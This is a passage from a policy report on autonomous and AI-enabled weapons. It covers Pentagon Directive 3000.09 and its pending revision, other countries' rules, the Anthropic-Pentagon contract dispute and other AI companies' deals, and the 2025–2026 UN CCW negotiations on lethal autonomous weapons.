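| Loitering munition that pursues only the vehicle an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| Munition that searches an area for any enemy radar, like the Harpy | Autonomous | Required twice |
| Automatic gun that fires at people approaching a base | Autonomous | Required twice |
| Maven Smart System | Not a weapon system | Directive does not apply |

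Weapons defending bases and ships are exempt because a missile raid leaves little time to respond. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, but the Pentagon ordinarily uses that word to include aircraft with people in them. Patriot in automatic mode therefore seems to qualify, even though its fatal mistakes in 2003 involved crewed jets. The exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify. Losing an empty boat is less serious than losing a crew, so the firing rule set out earlier would require stronger evidence before shooting to protect one. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review.

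The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission.

The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapon System Working Group brings together lawyers, testers, engineers and military planners. It advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems the reviewers may find. It also helps the senior officials prepare their decisions, but it cannot approve or veto a weapon itself.

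Outsiders know little about the results of the Pentagon's reviews. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews four years later, the Pentagon still said little.

Congress now gets more information than the public. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and notify Congress of waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI rules, also requires an annual report listing every lethal autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved or that has received a waiver. Congress can therefore find out whether the Pentagon is using its procedure, but a list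 of approvals doesn't show how well the weapons performed in tests.

### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires systems to be reliable and controllable. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

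People who know the policy well disagree about how worrying this is. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the policy's 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned about the update because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should pass a law requiring humans to make decisions about the use of force.

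The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted such a law. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports, the draft would require ways for operators to intervene, records of how each weapon selected its targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. It would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would have to test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. In July it was uncertain whether the new rules would pass.

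The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a headquarters that would unite the services' scattered drone programmes and begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons quickly. More weapons and more frequent software updates could mean more reviews for the same few senior officials.

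### Rules in other countries

Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits in advance, so a munition like the Harpy might comply. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. The defence ministry does not routinely publish its assessments of individual weapons.

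France says it will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2021, the defence ministry's ethics committee defined such weapons as ones that could change the limits commanders set for them. It said commanders may let a "partially autonomous" weapon identify and engage targets within those limits. Most of the weapons described in this report would therefore be acceptable in principle under this policy.

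China's definition is also narrow. It has told other governments that it favours banning some autonomous weapons, but it describes these as having features such as being impossible to stop once launched. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, calls China's position strategically ambiguous. He cites Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found work on systems to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The requests do not show what officers would be allowed to do with these systems.

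Israel has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, and outsiders can't check the Israeli military's statement that analysts must examine every target. Even close allies word their policies differently. Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

Governments have tried to agree on common principles outside the treaty talks. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a non-binding document on responsible military AI, compared with about 60 at each of the two earlier summits. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that neither the United States nor China endorsed it. They warn that armed forces are adopting AI under a patchwork of policies and learning little from one another.

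### Keeping nuclear decisions with people

Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. This was the two countries' first such joint statement, a political commitment that did not provide for inspections or define "human control".

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, covering all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, not the information behind it. A president with three minutes to respond to a false alarm generated by software would still be making the decision, as Stanislav Petrov's superiors would have been in 1983 if he had reported the alarm as real.

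The Senate draft has a similar gap. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Russia has made no comparable joint commitment. Even its Cold War Perimeter system reportedly kept people involved, since it was designed to pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if an attack had killed the leadership.

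Outsiders cannot verify these promises, because launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. States may keep them anyway, since leaders have little to gain from giving up the decision, and an automated response to a false alarm could lead to the destruction of their own country. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would have more reason to automate.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

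In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to Hiebert, Anthropic was long the only AI company allowed on classified American defence networks. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons but not decision support, and Claude became part of the Maven Smart System.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that he also told the department to start requiring suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic asked to keep its two exceptions, but the Pentagon refused and set a deadline of 27 February.

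Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the day before that the company would not give way. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. He did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might one day be essential to national defence. He also pointed out that the Pentagon had threatened both to label Anthropic a security risk and to compel it to supply Claude as a vital product.

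The Pentagon said that it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a company set the limits, because elected leaders and the chain of command, rather than suppliers, are accountable for military operations. Another worry was practical: a force that had planned around a model could be in serious trouble if the maker restricted the model during a war.

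If the Pentagon had no plans for such weapons, Anthropic's condition would have had little practical effect. But Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that Anthropic's terms would have excluded, so accepting the condition would have let a private company set stricter limits than the government's own policy. The dispute was also narrower than much of the commentary suggested. Neither exception would have stopped the armed forces from using Claude to help people choose targets, as they were reportedly doing.

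On 27 February Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that had until then mainly threatened foreign firms. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. The Wall Street Journal and Axios, both cited by Hiebert, reported that American forces relied on Claude in the attack on Iran hours later. This counts against the claim that Claude was a danger, but it also illustrates the dependence that worried the Pentagon.

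Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had made it under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

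The majority's reasoning could apply to other suppliers, because any company that updates its own model can influence it. General policy already addresses this concern. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. According to an introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, many see this clause as a response to the Anthropic case.

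### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI banned military uses of its models until January 2024, when it removed the general ban from its usage policy. It reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's designation, and the head of its robotics team resigned in protest days later. OpenAI said its models would not direct autonomous weapons, but the contract wording it published limits this to cases where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause may prohibit very little, because Directive 3000.09 does not generally require a person to control each attack.

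OpenAI's national security chief argued that a technical limit gives better protection, because autonomous weapons need software on board and the Pentagon would reach the models only through the cloud, so nobody could install them in a drone. Cloud-only access would stop a drone that has lost its radio link from using the model, but a model in a data centre could still select a target and send the coordinates to a connected drone. Under the characterisation that governments adopted in September, the model and the drone could together form an autonomous weapon.

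After its employees protested against Project Maven, Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law in its AI principles. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The agreement reportedly stated that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

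Of the three, only Anthropic insisted on an exception that went beyond the government's own rules, and it lost the business. Luke Barnes, a New York University researcher quoted by Hiebert, warned of a "race to the bottom" if the Pentagon rewards the first company willing to cross an ethical line. A refusal by one supplier delays the buyer only until another accepts. Refusals have even less effect on small drones, whose recognition software can come from free, open-source models.

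### Limits that someone can check

A contract term is hard to enforce when the supplier cannot see how the customer uses the product. Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab. A company could monitor its model more closely by running it on its own computers, but then it could also switch the model off, which NSPM-11 forbids for systems that the armed forces depend on. If the government runs its own copy, the company may never learn that someone has broken the terms.

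Companies have more control over a model before they deliver it than afterward. They can decline to train it for target selection, publish its error rates, or refuse a contract and explain why. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI elsewhere, but it helped make an obscure directive a public issue.

Government rules apply whichever company supplies the software, but the same department writes them, grants the waivers and judges whether its weapons comply. The records of target selection in the Senate draft would help with this problem by letting investigators compare what the software reported with what the operator did. They would be most useful if they also covered decision support, which has figured in far more reported strikes than weapons that choose their own targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own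 right. The House draft takes a smaller step by requiring guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

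## The international negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons

A government can rewrite its own weapons policy at any time, as the Pentagon is now doing, but a treaty would be much harder to change. Since 2013, the parties to the CCW have been arguing about whether to write one. Their drafts, votes and deletions show fairly precisely which limits each will accept.

### From expert meetings to a rolling text

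The talks began as informal meetings of experts, held each year from 2014 to 2016. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) at their 2016 review conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party can take part, and a single objection can stop a decision.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The principles affirm that the law of war applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They prohibit nothing, which helps explain why all the parties could accept them.

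States failed to agree on anything stronger at the next review conference, in December 2021. Many countries wanted a ban, but the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among those opposed, according to *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021). The two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, then gained support, partly because states did not have to choose between banning all of them and banning none.

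In 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the elements would go into a treaty or a political declaration, or be shelved. In 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a single draft, known as the rolling text, which he revised over the next two years.

Support for negotiating a treaty grew in 2025 and 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, a bare majority of its 128 members. A majority isn't sufficient, because the CCW doesn't decide such matters by voting.

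### What changed between December and September

The GGE on LAWS's draft of 18 December 2025 was provisional, and the report the group adopted on 4 September 2026 is weaker in several places. Delegations described the differences the following week at a meeting to prepare for the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is the automatic transcript of that debate.

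| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No separate prohibition |
| Weapons that change their own mission | No significant changes without human intervention | Clause dropped |
| Legal review after a significant modification | States should carry one out | Clause dropped |
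| Ethical considerations | States should give them due regard | Clause dropped |
| Responsibility | Stays with states and people | Kept |

The small change in the wording on human control matters because the old phrase had been in dispute for years. The United States argued that the old phrase was a novel term with no basis in the law of war, that states interpreted it differently, and that treating judgement and control as one standard left even more room for disagreement (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). It wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties instead. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

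Italy said that under the report people can exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could include setting up a Harpy before launch. The report therefore does not require a person to approve each attack, which is the issue that most concerns the public. The December draft did not require this either, since it covered weapons whose operators had only set the target parameters, so the two texts are closer on this issue than the complaints suggest.

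The changes on predictability are harder to follow. Brazil complained that the report had lost references to reliability, predictability and traceability that were in "all the previous versions", but none of those words appears in the December draft. That draft asked states to ensure that people could adequately anticipate a weapon's effects, and it prohibited use when they could not anticipate and limit them. Ireland more precisely located the missing words in the chair's version of 5 June 2026. Negotiators had evidently strengthened this part of the text in the first half of the year, then lost the new words in September along with the older prohibition.

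During the last session, one delegation quoted in a United Nations transcript raised a reasonable technical objection to the words "predictable" and "explainable". It pointed out that they have separate technical meanings, and that a system needs to be only predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. An image classifier, as noted earlier, can be predictable without being explainable. This is a reason to define the terms, but a much weaker reason to drop the prohibition, which used neither of them. According to the chair, the report still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

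The December draft also contained the most practical limits. It said that states "should" control a weapon's effects by restricting the types of targets, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks the weapon could make on its own. Because of the word "should", a government could have accepted the whole list and ignored it. Norway said that the final report lists only some of the measures needed to maintain human control, and the ICRC said that it mostly recalls general rules where developers and users need specific guidance. At the September meeting, some governments listed clauses that had been lost, but none of them named the limits on time and area. The campaign group Maat for Peace asked afterwards for precise limits on both.

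Only one line in the December draft addressed automation bias, calling on states to prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible". Norway credited the September report with highlighting the need to reduce bias, while Mexico wanted firmer provisions. An army could have complied with the December line by putting a warning in a manual. The draft also called for training and understandable displays, which might help, but it did not mention the conditions that mattered most in the experiments described earlier: independent evidence, enough time to examine it, and real authority to refuse.

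Delegations disagreed on whether the report keeps the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it does, while Cuba said the approach had disappeared. Both views have some basis, since the report contains prohibitions but they largely repeat existing law. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said for the record that it reads every "must" in the text as referring only to a state's existing obligations.

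Before the report was adopted, the chair narrowed one ambiguity by stating for the record what a "specific group of targets" means, according to a United Nations transcript. As under the Pentagon's directive, the group must be one that people identified themselves, and a weapon is not exempt if they chose only a category of target. The statement does not settle how this definition applies when a chosen formation scatters.

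### The last fifteen hours

On 26 September the Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats had spent about 15 hours cutting safeguards from the draft. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises the article. Each country reportedly brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and changed the text faster than small delegations could follow. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) adds that the meeting was closed, with the cameras off and civil society observers sent out. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the United Nations did not respond to the Post's questions.

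Two of the three deletions the Post listed, the requirement for predictable and reliable systems and the clause on ethics, match what Ireland and others said on the record. Austria also confirmed the timing, complaining of "partly fundamental changes" that "a few delegations" had introduced at the last minute, and called the result "quite below our expectations." Austria did not name the delegations, so the claim that the United States and Russia were responsible rests mainly on the Post's sources and documents.

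The third deletion, a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike, is harder to match to the drafts. The December version asked states to ensure that a human assessed the legal obligations, particularly for the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, but it did not require people to verify the targets. A rule requiring someone to check each target would have outlawed the Harpy and most of the other weapons the text was meant to regulate. The sources may have been describing the weaker clause, or a stronger one added during 2026.

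The Post also noted that some of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The Pentagon can waive or rewrite its directive, but it would lose some of that freedom if the same words became an international standard. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the newspaper that the United States had similarly preferred voluntary guidelines to binding rules in debates about cyber operations and space.

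In den Bosch defended the report as a "monumental result". He said that it matched no single delegation's preferred outcome, that every delegation had made difficult concessions, and that the work was not finished. After a decade of failure, governments including Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel had agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is and had accepted that its users need control and human judgement to comply with the law. Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, called the agreement a significant diplomatic breakthrough, though he criticised the wording. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the text as a good enough basis for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress made.

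### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The group's mandate ended with the report, and the parties had to decide on the next one at their review conference in November. The ICRC's delegate said the old mandate was finished and urged them not to renew it. Panama suggested that if the parties did renew it, they should at least cut the meetings to five days.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres also pressed for negotiations to start. He had set 2026 as the deadline, and in August he and the president of the ICRC renewed a joint appeal for bans and restrictions, warning that "the risks have intensified" (Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026)). Seven countries proposed launching negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

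The most detailed account of the conference is by Magnus Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the week began badly on Monday 16 November, when Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

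By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". The second change would allow almost any kind of agreement, including a non-binding one, whereas a protocol would be a binding addition to the convention.

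The majority then gave up one point after another. On Friday afternoon the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Later drafts called for an ordinary protocol, then for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then for the same instrument without that presumption. At about two on Saturday morning the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by half past three. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

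The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target date of 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this result to American and Russian opposition. Løvold's step-by-step account supports this more strongly for Russia than for the United States, since the final-night objections he describes were Russian.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The new mandate goes further than the old one, since it calls for an instrument rather than just elements of one. There is also an encouraging precedent. In 2002 the CCW's parties gave a group a mandate to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions left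 behind after wars, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol.

That mandate, however, used the word "negotiate". A group told to "elaborate" could spend two years lengthening the September report and say it had fulfilled its mandate. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years", and Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

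Both sides may be giving too much weight to the verb in the mandate. Even if the conference had agreed to "negotiate, by consensus", Russia or the United States could have vetoed the result in 2028. But a stronger mandate would have made a veto more embarrassing and obliged delegations to bargain over rules they might have to follow. The November decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, and any state that dislikes the answer can block it.

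### What the governments want

**Russia** told the September meeting that it did "not see any convincing arguments" for further restrictions or prohibitions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. It also wants to keep the subject inside the CCW and calls discussion elsewhere counterproductive. Russia has a veto in the CCW but not in the General Assembly, which helps explain this preference.

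The United States said in September that the group "simply needs more time" on some issues, including how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It proposed a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings and technical subgroups. These issues are difficult, as earlier sections have shown. But the Post's account suggests that American diplomats had just helped to remove text on some of them, and asking for more time is also an effective way to delay a treaty.

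India wanted further deliberation too. "Stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided", its ambassador said, adding that states face different security situations and that no rule should hold back legitimate research. Israel praised the report for leaving the document's own legal status open and said little else. Turkey, home to the maker of the Kargu-2, said more bluntly that the GGE's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

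**China** called for the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept. It sounds friendlier to a treaty than Russia does, but its definition of what a treaty should ban leaves very little to ban. In a 2022 working paper it listed five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
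3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, a machine that kills indiscriminately but has an off switch would fall outside the definition. So would the Harpy, which attacks only radars and does not learn. Few armies would want a weapon with all five, and the fourth, indiscriminate effect, would alone make it illegal. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it might plan to build. However, the paper said the list might not be complete, so China could widen it later.

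**The United Kingdom** called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject and asked for a mandate with broad support, but did not say it should be a mandate to negotiate. **France** said its own preference could be a negotiating mandate, but it would work with others on something everyone could accept. **Germany** would have liked more in the September report but, on reflection, considered it an excellent result given how far apart the parties were. France, Germany, Belgium and Singapore also circulated a paper on possible next steps.

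**Austria** and **Brazil** wanted negotiations on a protocol immediately. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not solve the problems the last one left, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Brazil acknowledged that the CCW offered the best path but said a protocol "cannot be indefinitely postponed". **Pakistan**, which has called for a ban since 2013, told the November conference that it faced "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Pakistan has particular reason to worry because its neighbour India has bought the Harpy.

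Ukraine, which probably has more at stake than any other country, did not speak in the September debate on the report. It has endorsed non-binding principles on military AI. Ukraine is short of soldiers and under attack from a larger neighbour, so it has an obvious reason to avoid promising more.

### Votes and summits outside the CCW

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes better indicate how many governments favour action. The Assembly first adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2023 and has since adopted others.

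| Year | In favour | Against | States that voted no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The main change in the voting is that the United States switched from yes to no. These resolutions asked for reports and consultations and did not commit anyone to a treaty, so it is easy to read too much into their large majorities. More than 160 governments voted for the 2025 resolution, but by the following August only about 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the GGE's text.

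The Assembly also votes on a separate resolution about military AI in general. The United States supported it in 2024 but opposed it in 2025, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American diplomats said the resolution risked leading down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

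China and the United States have similarly retreated from the declarations made at summits on responsible military AI. Hiebert recounts that China endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the one from Seoul in 2024, which the United States signed. Neither country backed the document from the Spanish summit described earlier. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 supported it, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine (Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*).

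Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides do better if both show restraint than if neither does, but each does better by abandoning restraint whatever the other does. This explains why governments hesitate to sign a binding treaty. It is a less convincing explanation for refusing to sign the Spanish document, which no one could enforce and which would have placed very little burden on its signatories. A government that refuses even that may object to international rules in principle, or may not want the document quoted against it later.

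### Where decision support fits

The GGE's characterisation leaves out software that only advises people. Lavender and Maven, as officials and journalists have described them, would not be lethal autonomous weapons under the September report, so even a strict treaty based on that text would not cover them.

Governments have begun to discuss such software elsewhere. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that since 2023 governments have given more attention to military AI as a whole, mainly in the General Assembly, the Security Council and the summits. The 2025 resolution on military AI authorised a three-day exchange of views among states in 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the recent UN discussions as an additional forum for working out international norms.

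Keeping decision support separate from autonomous weapons has some advantages, because decision support includes everything from map displays to lists of people to kill, and adding it all to the GGE's agenda could have prevented any agreement. But the separation would also let armed forces avoid a treaty's rules by having a person rubber-stamp each target, as described earlier. The clause on automation bias does not prevent this, because it applies only to autonomous weapons and not to the systems that advise people.

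### The routes that remain

The CCW remains the only forum in which all the main military powers have agreed to discuss limits on these weapons. In September, South Africa, South Korea and India all warned against splitting the work among several forums. South Africa wants negotiations, so this is not just a delaying tactic. A rule that the United States, Russia and China had accepted would affect most of the weapons that matter, but these countries will accept only what suits them. After thirteen years of talks, that seems to be little more than a restatement of existing law, and the November mandate does not change their incentives.

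Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of at least 18 parties can ask for a conference to consider a new protocol, an option Panama mentioned in September. The states that favour negotiations could therefore get their conference without consensus, but they would probably still need consensus to adopt a protocol there, because the convention requires parties to adopt additional protocols in the same way as the original text.

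A General Assembly process would remove the veto. The best precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference, so supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly can also start negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty shows the method's limits, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

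States could also negotiate among themselves outside the United Nations. After states in the CCW had agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, Canada led separate negotiations that produced a treaty in 1997. Norway led similar negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bombs over a wide area, and these produced a treaty in 2008. Both negotiations took less than two years. Løvold concludes from the November conference that governments serious about protecting people will have to negotiate elsewhere.

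The three routes are compatible. Governments could take part in the CCW's work until 2028 while drafting a separate treaty, and the threat of that treaty might make the CCW more productive. It could also give Russia and the United States an excuse to stop cooperating there.

### A treaty without the main military powers

Singapore argued against going ahead without the states that have significant capabilities. Its delegate said in September that if they did not join, the treaty would "hardly be considered effective". A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so if Russia, the United States, China, Israel, India and Turkey stayed out, it would not bar any of them from making or using autonomous weapons. If Ukraine joined, it would give up a weapon that Russia could still use against Ukrainian soldiers.

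Some members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably soon leave it if they felt threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty on anti-personnel mines since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they want mines to defend their borders. They would presumably be even more reluctant to give up a new kind of drone.

A partial treaty could still be useful because it would control what its members' own forces may buy and use, and those members could include many of America's allies. If it also barred members from helping anyone else make banned weapons, as the mine treaty does, it would apply to companies in those countries. If Germany joined, for example, a German firm that writes recognition software for drones would have to obey the rules wherever it sold the software. Banks and engineers would also know which products were unacceptable.

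A treaty might also influence states that don't join it. The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but for several years its policy was to use them only in defence of South Korea. That influence was fragile, since in 2024 the United States decided to send such mines to Ukraine. Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise than mines because a victim of an autonomous drone looks the same as a victim of a piloted one. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of children maimed by them years after a war.

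More fundamentally, that similarity makes any treaty hard to verify, whether or not the great powers join. Inspectors can count missiles or watch soldiers destroy mines, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software will wait for human approval, and an army could change the software after they left. Uppsala University (2026) argues that verification has worked when rivals trusted each other and both felt vulnerable, and that those conditions no longer hold. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

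Negotiators could choose rules that are easier to check. A ban on weapons that target people would be hard to verify from the hardware, but a duty to keep tamper-resistant records of each attack would give investigators evidence to examine afterwards. If the rules limited how long a munition may search, the size of its battery or fuel tank would give some evidence of compliance, though an army could still set a shorter search time than the hardware allows. The December 2025 draft already asked states to investigate incidents that might have broken the law, but it left those investigations to the state that had fired the weapon.
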